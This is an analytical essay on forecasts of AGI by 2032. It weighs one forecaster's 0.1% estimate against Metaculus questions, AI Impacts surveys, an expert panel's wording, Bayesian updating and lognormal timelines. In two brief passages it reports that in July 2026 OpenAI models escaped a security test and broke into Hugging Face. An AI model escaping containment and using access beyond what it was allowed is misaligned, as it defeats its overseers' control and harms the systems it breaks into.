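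Anthropic's claim that its model Claude helped to discover a new enzyme system, reported by Reuters in September 2026, is in dispute. A research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model may have contributed much less than the announcement implied. Outsiders cannot easily judge such cases, because a model that has been given most of an answer can look as if it found the answer itself.

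Bouchard's definition requires AGI to be at least as good as people at producing original ideas, which takes much more than producing some. Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can check a proof, so a model can try many arguments and keep those that work. Computers can't check new ideas in economics or philosophy this way. The 2026 results refute the claim that language models can't have new ideas, but they are much weaker evidence that AI can have them in every field.

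### Profits and productivity

Bouchard considered useful work a much better test of AI than benchmarks, and cited a METR study in which programmers became 19% less productive when they used an AI assistant. If AI could do what its test scores implied, companies should have been replacing workers or getting more work out of them.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Few of Bouchard's other reasons have held up as well as this one.

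The evidence on profits has less bearing on whether AGI will exist by 2032. Companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so their profits may reflect AI as it was a few years ago. Bouchard's definition also requires only that AGI be able to do what people can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required it to be in use throughout the economy, so slow adoption would bear directly on their forecast.

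### A million more data centres

The scaling argument looks most like one that could justify a very low probability, because it appeals to a physical limit. AI companies had improved their language models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. Bouchard cited Toby Ord's calculation that a further increase of the same size in this training would need a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Bouchard's December 2025 post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* quotes another of Ord's examples, Grok 4, which xAI had already trained on 200,000 chips.

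Each such increase is roughly a millionfold. To complete one in seven years, companies would have to increase this training about sevenfold every year, and Bouchard expected only a modest gain from doing so. It is reasonable to give that a probability below 0.1%.

But the limit applies only to improving AI by doing far more of the same kind of training. Between October 2025 and October 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-2 more than tripled and the longest time horizon grew at least fourfold, although nobody built a million data centres. Better methods can replace some of the computation, as they did in the image-recognition work that Davidson used. A forecaster who uses Ord's calculation to support 0.1% for AGI must also believe that no improvement in methods will be large enough.

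Bouchard gave other reasons to expect a slowdown, including an estimate by Epoch AI that language models will run out of training data around 2028. That date hasn't arrived, so the estimate could still prove right.

### Learning from little experience

Bouchard used AlphaStar, a program by Google's DeepMind that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, to calculate how slowly AI learns. AlphaStar studied a large number of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard assumed that a professional player had spent 16 hours a day on the game from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of nonstop play. By this calculation, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did.

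Bouchard deliberately overstated how much practice the human needs, to be generous to AI. If a professional needs 10,000 hours, AlphaStar needed over 50,000 times as much practice. But a new player already knows what a map, an army and a bluff are, while AlphaStar had to learn everything from the game. The comparison also uses a program from 2019. Bouchard acknowledged that AI had since become better at learning from less data, but said it wasn't improving nearly fast enough. On ARC-AGI-3, a more recent test, the gap between AI and people has narrowed quickly.

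AI systems still don't learn permanently from their work. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) makes this point, and DT Next's *AI hype* argues it at greater length. Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and they stay fixed while people use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This didn't change their weights, so they learned nothing from it.

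A system can still use information that it keeps in view or writes down. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that managing this information well matters a great deal, at least in a short game. An employee who has spent ten years in a job draws on far more experience, and it isn't clear that notes can replace it.

Some kinds of experience are also hard to collect. Bouchard gave the example of psychotherapy, where privacy rules make recordings so scarce that even human students have trouble getting them. A system that needs thousands of times more examples than a student could never get enough, but the scarcity wouldn't be a serious obstacle for a system that learned as efficiently as the student.

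Learning from video is another unsolved problem on Bouchard's list. In November 2025, AI could not learn from video nearly as well as from text, and Bouchard believed that AGI must be able to see. But according to a footnote, Bouchard claimed only that nobody knew when a solution would come, not that one within seven years was extremely unlikely. That makes AGI by 2032 less likely, but it doesn't bring the probability anywhere near 0.1%.

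Research would be a good place to notice an AI that learns as people do, since researchers constantly face problems nobody has seen before. Bouchard thought a system couldn't do a researcher's job if it couldn't adapt using only a little data. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own research. That fits Bouchard's view, although AI could do much useful research without doubling the pace.

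### From 0.1% to 0.5%

A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. If the year's results were five times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2032 as in one that doesn't, the odds would rise to 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%.

| Bayes factor | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9% | 2% |

Five is only an illustration. To choose a Bayes factor, a forecaster has to judge how surprising the results would be in a world without AGI by 2032. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 would not be very surprising in such a world, because AI has beaten many other tests without becoming AGI, so they might deserve a factor of less than 2. The puzzles, the software projects and the proofs also shouldn't each get a separate factor because, like the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, they aren't independent.

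If Bouchard's reasons for the forecast were right, some results were improbable. Anyone who expected agents to improve slowly and doubted that language models would ever have a new idea must have given a low probability to what METR and OpenAI reported in 2026. Those results are direct evidence against the belief that language models can't generalise. They raise the probability of AGI only as far as the forecast depended on that belief.

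Suppose a forecaster started with a 2% chance that language models can generalise well enough to lead to AGI. She gave AGI by 2032 a 3% chance if they can and a 0.04% chance if they can't, for a total of 0.1%. If the year's results are ten times as probable if language models can generalise this well as if they can't, her 2% becomes 17% and her total becomes 0.54%. The evidence has a Bayes factor of 10 for her belief about language models, but only about 5 for AGI by 2032.

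But a year has also passed without AGI, which slightly lowers the probability. If the yearly chance is constant, 0.1% over seven years becomes about 0.09% over six.

Someone who expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI should raise her forecast proportionally less. Suppose she gives that route a 10% chance by 2032 and agrees with the first forecaster about language models. Good results from language models are about equally probable whether or not the other approach succeeds in time, so they don't change her 10%. Her estimate for the language-model route rises by the same half a percentage point or so, which makes the first forecast five times higher but only takes her total from just over 10% to about 10.5%.

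She might raise her 10% a little if better AI tools help researchers working on other approaches, or lower it if the success of language models makes it even harder for those researchers to get funding, which Bouchard already thought was a problem.

### One in 5,000, then one in 10,000

Bouchard's published estimates fell during November 2025. In the post of 8 November, Bouchard added that a best guess for AGI by the end of 2032 might be below 1 in 10,000. On 28 November, Bouchard put the probability of AGI by the end of 2034 at significantly less than 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. In a later comment, Bouchard called AGI "much less than 0.01% likely in the next decade".

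The change from 0.1% to 0.02% came from a second look at the comparison with Jill Stein, not from new evidence about AI. Bouchard found that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given a 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) chance of winning to Evan McMullin, an independent candidate in 2016. Even that figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how the House of Representatives would vote if nobody won an Electoral College majority.

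A reader objected that McMullin's chances have nothing to do with AGI. Bouchard answered that the underlying intuition hadn't changed, but 0.1% had expressed it poorly. That is coherent, but lowering 0.1% to 0.02% is as large a change as evidence with a Bayes factor of 5 against AGI would justify. If a forecaster can change her number that much because she looked up an old election forecast, she can't distinguish well between 0.1% and 0.02% by intuition.

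AGI within nine years also seemed less likely to Bouchard than a person being struck by lightning in that time, a risk of about 1 in 135,000. Bouchard admitted that chances well below 0.1% are hard to grasp intuitively and that any precision about AGI is an illusion. In the same discussion, Bouchard dropped the "95% confidence" attached to the forecast after a reader explained that it counted the same uncertainty twice.

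To get from 0.01% to 10%, a forecaster needs results about 1,100 times more probable if AGI is on the way than if it isn't. Results 5 times more probable (a Bayes factor of 5) would raise her estimate only to 0.05%. In October 2026, Bouchard was still arguing against the opposing view and posted *The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI*.

### Should a forecaster move towards the others?

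Bouchard felt an impulse to give higher numbers and attributed it to a wish to "herd" towards other people's predictions. Bouchard resisted because herding is a bad practice, and because many people who expected AGI very soon seemed not to know that most experts disagreed with them. Byrnes similarly met newcomers to AI safety at a conference in 2025 who had apparently never considered that today's kind of model might not lead to AGI.

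Herding can mean that a forecaster publishes a number she doesn't believe in, just to fit in, which makes the group's forecasts less useful. But a forecaster who changes her mind because well-informed people disagree with her is using evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than a typical individual's.

The complaint about ignorance is a good reason to discount the people it applies to, but Byrnes knew the opposing arguments and still thought the figure far too confident. In another comment, defending people who work at AI companies, Bouchard warned that dismissing people as biased on thin grounds can leave someone in "a deluded bubble". The warning applies equally to dismissing those who expect AGI soon.

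A forecaster should also check how other forecasts define AGI. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 alone, based on public forecasting sites. A commenter pointed out that under one of the questions behind such figures, a system would count as AGI if it passed a Turing test and three narrower tests. A forecaster who moved towards the 10% figure would be moving towards a forecast for a milestone that is easier to reach.

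Bouchard argued that a very low probability of AGI by 2032 looks less unusual among AI experts or superforecasters, whose median dates for AGI fall after 2045. But someone can expect AGI after 2045 and still give it a fair chance by 2032. A forecaster who gives AGI a 0.1% chance by the end of 2032 and even odds by the end of 2045 has to expect the average yearly chance to be about 360 times higher from 2033. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were sceptical too, but they still gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030.

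How far to move also depends on how one combines the forecasts. Suppose Bouchard's 0.1% gets 90% of the weight and an opposing forecast of 10% gets the rest. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which lets a very low forecast pull the result down much further, gives 0.16%. A forecaster who uses the second method can give her opponents a little weight and stay close to 0.1%, though her forecast will still end up above it.

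## How the definition of AGI and the wording of a question change the probability

A forecaster needs to know which question other people answered before she moves her estimate towards theirs. The surveys and forecasting sites people cite currently give median dates for the arrival of AGI ranging from 2028 to 2098. Some of that seventy-year range reflects disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from differences in definitions and wording.

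### Two questions on Metaculus

The easier of Metaculus' two main AGI questions asks when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system. A single program must pass four tests:

- hold a typed conversation well enough that judges can't tell it from a person
- score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
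- learn to explore every room of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play

Metaculus' question about what it now calls weakly general AI appears in an older copy as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. An old Metaculus figure for "AGI" may therefore refer to weakly general AI.

The harder question, about the "first general AI system", requires the system to hold a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also average 90% on the MMLU exams, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions when given a robot body.

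In August 2025, the median forecast for the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2027. The 1,674 forecasters gave a 25% chance by January 2026 and a 75% chance by June 2030. By July 2026, the median shown in Metaculus' list of AGI questions had moved sixteen months later, to August 2028, although AI had improved a great deal in the meantime.

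One likely reason is that nobody has put one system through all four tests. The conversation test refers to a prize from a contest last held in 2019, and AI companies gain little from having their best model explore an old video game under formal test conditions. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone will run all four tests on one system.

The median for the harder question has hardly moved. It was September 2032 in a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki and October 2032 in July, with about 1,900 forecasters. Metaculus users give roughly even odds that a system will meet the harder criteria by the end of 2032. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small prediction market with the same criteria, has shown an expected date in 2036, but that date is a mean, which a few very late dates can pull well past the median.

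Even the harder criteria may be too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a system that can't acquire new abilities could meet them. Bouchard's definition would exclude such a system because it couldn't learn as people do. The Manifold question stood at 76% for "yes", but only seven people had traded on it, so that figure is very weak evidence.

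### Every task, or every occupation

AI Impacts' surveys show the effect of wording more clearly, because they ask similar people differently worded questions. They ask some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They ask others about "full automation of labour", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

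In October 2023, Korzekwa and co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, it gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the new medians as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation.

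An occupation is made up of tasks, so AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Therefore, full automation of labour, as AI Impacts defines it, can't come later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the surveyed researchers put it 56 years later. Some of them may think that a nurse's job is more than a list of tasks, or may have imagined hospitals actually replacing their nurses. According to the survey report, the reason for such a large gap is unknown.

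A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore both quote the 2023 survey accurately. It implies a 10% to 50% chance by 2032 if the question is about tasks, and a chance below 10% if it is about occupations. Both figures assume no major disruption to science, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lowered their estimate to allow for wars, pandemics and depressions.

The medians have also moved quickly. The median date for AI being able to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to find participants. That may not matter much, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel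 found little difference between forecasts from people in industry and from other experts.

### A panel that decides by vote

The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, who answer new questions every month. The institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

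The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

People usually quote 2050 without the assumption. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in about 2057. This is a rough estimate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

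| Question | Who answered, and when | Median | Chance by about 2030–2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | about 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 | 75% by June 2030 (August 2025 forecast) |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 | about 50% by October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | 10–50% by 2032 (2023 survey) |
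| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | not in its summary |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 | below 10% by 2032 (2023 survey) |

We can't rank these definitions from easy to hard. The panel's median is about 18 years later than the median for Metaculus' harder question, even though that question requires a robot to build a model car and the panel's AGI needs no physical skill. Outperforming most professionals in every office job may be much harder than passing Metaculus' four tests. But different people answered the two questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definition.

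The panel's method of deciding also matters when probabilities are very low. Suppose an expert gives AGI by some date a 0.1% chance, but gives a 2% chance that most of the panel will wrongly declare that it exists. Her correct answer to the institute's question is about 2.1%, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that the panel is wrong.

### The 23% for rapid progress

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow version, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, write respectable short stories, and load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid version, it writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer, and develops cures for cancer by itself. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

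The experts then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as "best matching" the state of AI. On average they said 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute's report, and *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post, originally presented the 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario.

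In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (November 2025), Bouchard objected, among other things, that the report had dropped the words "best matching". The panel has to choose the best match among three descriptions, so a world that falls well short of the rapid description still counts as rapid if the moderate one fits even less well. The probability that a description fits best can therefore be higher than the probability that it comes true.

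Bouchard also noticed that the answers were predictions of how the panel would vote, not probabilities. An expert who predicts that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think the chance of rapid progress is higher or lower than 23%, just as an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may give that candidate an 80% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through an example. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. Her average expectation is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is her best answer when the penalty is the square of the error, which is the institute's scoring rule. If the penalty were the plain size of the error, her best answer would be 20%.

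We can also work backwards from the published 23% to the chance of rapid progress it implies. If a% of the panel would choose "rapid" when it is true and b% would choose it when it isn't, that chance is (23 − b)/(a − b).

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is true | Share choosing it if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
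| 60% | 0% | 38% |

In the first row, the published figure equals the probability only because everyone on the panel votes correctly. Some experts may also have misread the question, which is three and a half pages long with the three descriptions. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. If most of the experts simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, 23% may be close to what they believed, but nobody can check this.

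Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, agreed that the results needed the words "best matching". He defended asking about votes because in 2030 the institute will be able to count them and reward accurate forecasters. It couldn't do that if it asked whether progress had "really" been rapid. By early December the institute had corrected both the report and the post to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". His colleague Ezra Karger said the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it concerned one question out of 18.

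The uncorrected version was still circulating that month. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote on a technology blog that the average expert saw only a 23% chance that the world would closely mirror the rapid scenario.

Bouchard's main complaint was that even the slow scenario was far too fast, which remains in dispute. Bouchard called the scenario nearly AGI or AGI outright, and later put the chance of it happening by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. As evidence that it was too fast to serve as the minimum, Bouchard cited a median forecast on Metaculus of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot. Murphy replied that some on the panel thought the slow scenario had already happened.

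Bouchard and Murphy disagreed partly because they read the description differently. Bouchard assessed whether AI could do everything on the list, whereas Murphy said a description could be the best match even if some of its details were wrong. Since then, AI has probably met the standard for software jobs, judging by METR's time horizons, but household robots are further behind. A fourth option for progress slower than all three descriptions would have removed much of the disagreement.

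Bouchard also worried that starting from an ambitious minimum had pushed the answers up. Such effects can be large. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

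Murphy thought this was mainly a problem with measuring very small probabilities, not with wording in general. If so, forecasts of 0.1% call for particular care. Bouchard's own numbers came from comparisons with hopeless presidential candidates and lightning, which might push them down just as a percentage scale can push others up. A forecaster can answer in both formats and see whether the answers agree.

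The 23% is still useful as a forecast of how the panel will vote in 2030, and the institute can score it then. It is also weak evidence that the average expert gives rapid progress more than a negligible chance, since otherwise she would have to expect nearly a quarter of her colleagues to be wrong. But it isn't a probability of AGI by 2030, and Murphy said he wouldn't use the question to judge extreme outcomes. The scenarios can also serve as assumptions, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), where the panel estimated how likely various harms would be in particular scenarios. Those estimates don't require knowing how likely the scenarios are.

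### A late median and an early chance

A median date is when the forecast probability of AGI reaches 50%, but we can infer very little from it about how much of that 50% falls in the first few years. Suppose a forecaster's median is 2050, which is 24 years away. If the chance is the same every year, the chance of AGI within six years is 1 − 0.5^(6/24), or about 16%.

She may instead think the yearly chance starts low and rises later. A common model for this is a lognormal curve, in which the natural logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The "spread" is the standard deviation of that logarithm, and it is smaller when she is surer of the date. To find the chance within six years when her median is 24 years, she divides the logarithm of 6/24, which is −1.39, by the spread. With a spread of 1, six years is 1.39 standard deviations below the median, so the chance is about 8%, the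 share of a bell curve below that point.

| Curve with its median 24 years away | Chance within six years | About two thirds of the probability falls between |
|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 16% | 6 and 63 years |
| Lognormal, spread 1 | 8% | 9 and 65 years |
| Lognormal, spread 0.5 | 0.3% | 15 and 40 years |
| Lognormal, spread 0.45 | 0.1% | 15 and 38 years |

All four forecasters would give 2050 as their median, but the first gives AGI by 2032 about 160 times the chance that the last does. A forecaster on this kind of curve can combine a median of 2050 with a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032 only if she is quite sure when AGI will arrive. The middle half of her probability would fall between about 2044 and 2058, whereas the panel's runs from 2039 to 2065.

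That position is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's view that the future of science is unpredictable, because greater uncertainty about the date puts more probability on the early years as well as the late ones. For the six-year chance to be 0.1%, the median would have to be about 130 years away with a spread of 1, or more than 4,000 years away with a constant yearly chance.

The panel's figures suggest a probability much higher than 0.1%. A lognormal curve fitted to its 25% and 50% dates has a spread of about 0.9 and gives roughly 6% by 2032, or about 5% after multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute didn't publish this estimate, and the probability in the early years could be lower than the quartiles suggest, but it would have to be about fifty times lower to reach 0.1%.

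In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median forecast for AI that could do every task was 24 years away, but researchers still gave a 10% chance of it within about four years. For AI that could do every occupation, the median was 93 years away, with a 10% chance within 14 years. These figures combine many people's forecasts, so they spread the probability over more years than a typical person's forecast does. Even so, they show that researchers with late medians don't always give tiny early probabilities.

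Bouchard is therefore only partly right that 0.1% looks less unusual beside medians after 2045. A forecaster whose median is 2050 is closer to Bouchard than one whose median is 2030, but may still give AGI by 2032 a 5% or 10% chance, which is 50 or 100 times Bouchard's.

A forecaster can avoid this conclusion by assuming a minimum wait, such as no AGI for at least seven years, and staying very uncertain about what happens after that. Her forecast is then coherent, but her 0.1% comes entirely from the assumed minimum, and her late median does not support it.

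A group's median can also hide the views of a large minority. If six people say 0.1% and five say 20%, their median is 0.1%, although their average is about 9%. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so quite a few of those experts might agree with Bouchard. We would know only if the institute published how many of them put the probability of AGI by 2032 below 1%.

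### When the definition does the work

A very low probability of AGI can be correct if the definition is strict. Bouchard's definition would exclude a system that did most office work cheaply but needed a thousand examples to learn a procedure that a person learns from one. Under that definition, a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032 could be correct even if millions of people lose their jobs to AI by then.

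The panel's answers suggest that large effects without AGI are quite likely. Experts also rated AI in 2040 on a scale of how much technologies change society. On average, they gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity did, including 35% for something closer to agriculture or even the rise of humans. But they gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Even if AI matters as much as electricity in every case where AGI arrives, that leaves about a 50% chance that it matters that much without being AGI.

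Some effects that people associate with AGI have already arrived without it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. A security planner who had read only that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely would have learned nothing about that risk.

A loose definition can instead make the probability high but uninformative. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of the researchers said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. For the first group, the probability of AGI by 2032 is 100%, but an employer learns very little from that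 about which jobs AI can do. More than half of the researchers also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

Metaculus' weakly general AI could also arrive without much effect on anyone, because few people's jobs consist of tasks like answering exam questions or playing Atari games. The same person can reasonably give it a 75% chance by 2030 and Bouchard's AGI a 0.1% chance by 2032. If she reports only one of those numbers as her probability of "AGI", her readers will badly misunderstand her.

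### What a forecast has to state

Two people with different numbers may not disagree at all until each has specified:

- **Ability:** which tasks the system must do, how well, and compared with whom. The panel leaves out physical work, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include it.
- **Cost and reliability:** whether AGI may cost five times as much as a person, as the panel allows, or must be cheaper, as AI Impacts requires.
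- **Existence or use:** whether one working system is enough, or companies must also have adopted it.
- **Dates:** when the period begins and ends. "Within seven years" means something different a year later.
- **Judge:** who decides that AGI has arrived, and what happens if nobody runs the tests.
- **Assumptions:** whether the number assumes that there is no major war, or that AGI arrives before 2100.
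- **Routes:** whether the forecast covers every kind of AI or only today's language models.
- **Type of number:** whether it is one person's probability, a group's median or average, or a predicted share of votes.

Bouchard's forecast gives a definition and an end date but doesn't say who would decide whether it came true, and people could argue for years about whether a system learns as efficiently as a person. A Metaculus user who gives even odds of a "general AI system" by October 2032 might disagree with Bouchard a lot or very little, because the two forecasts answer different questions. The quickest way to find out would be for each of them to answer the other's question.
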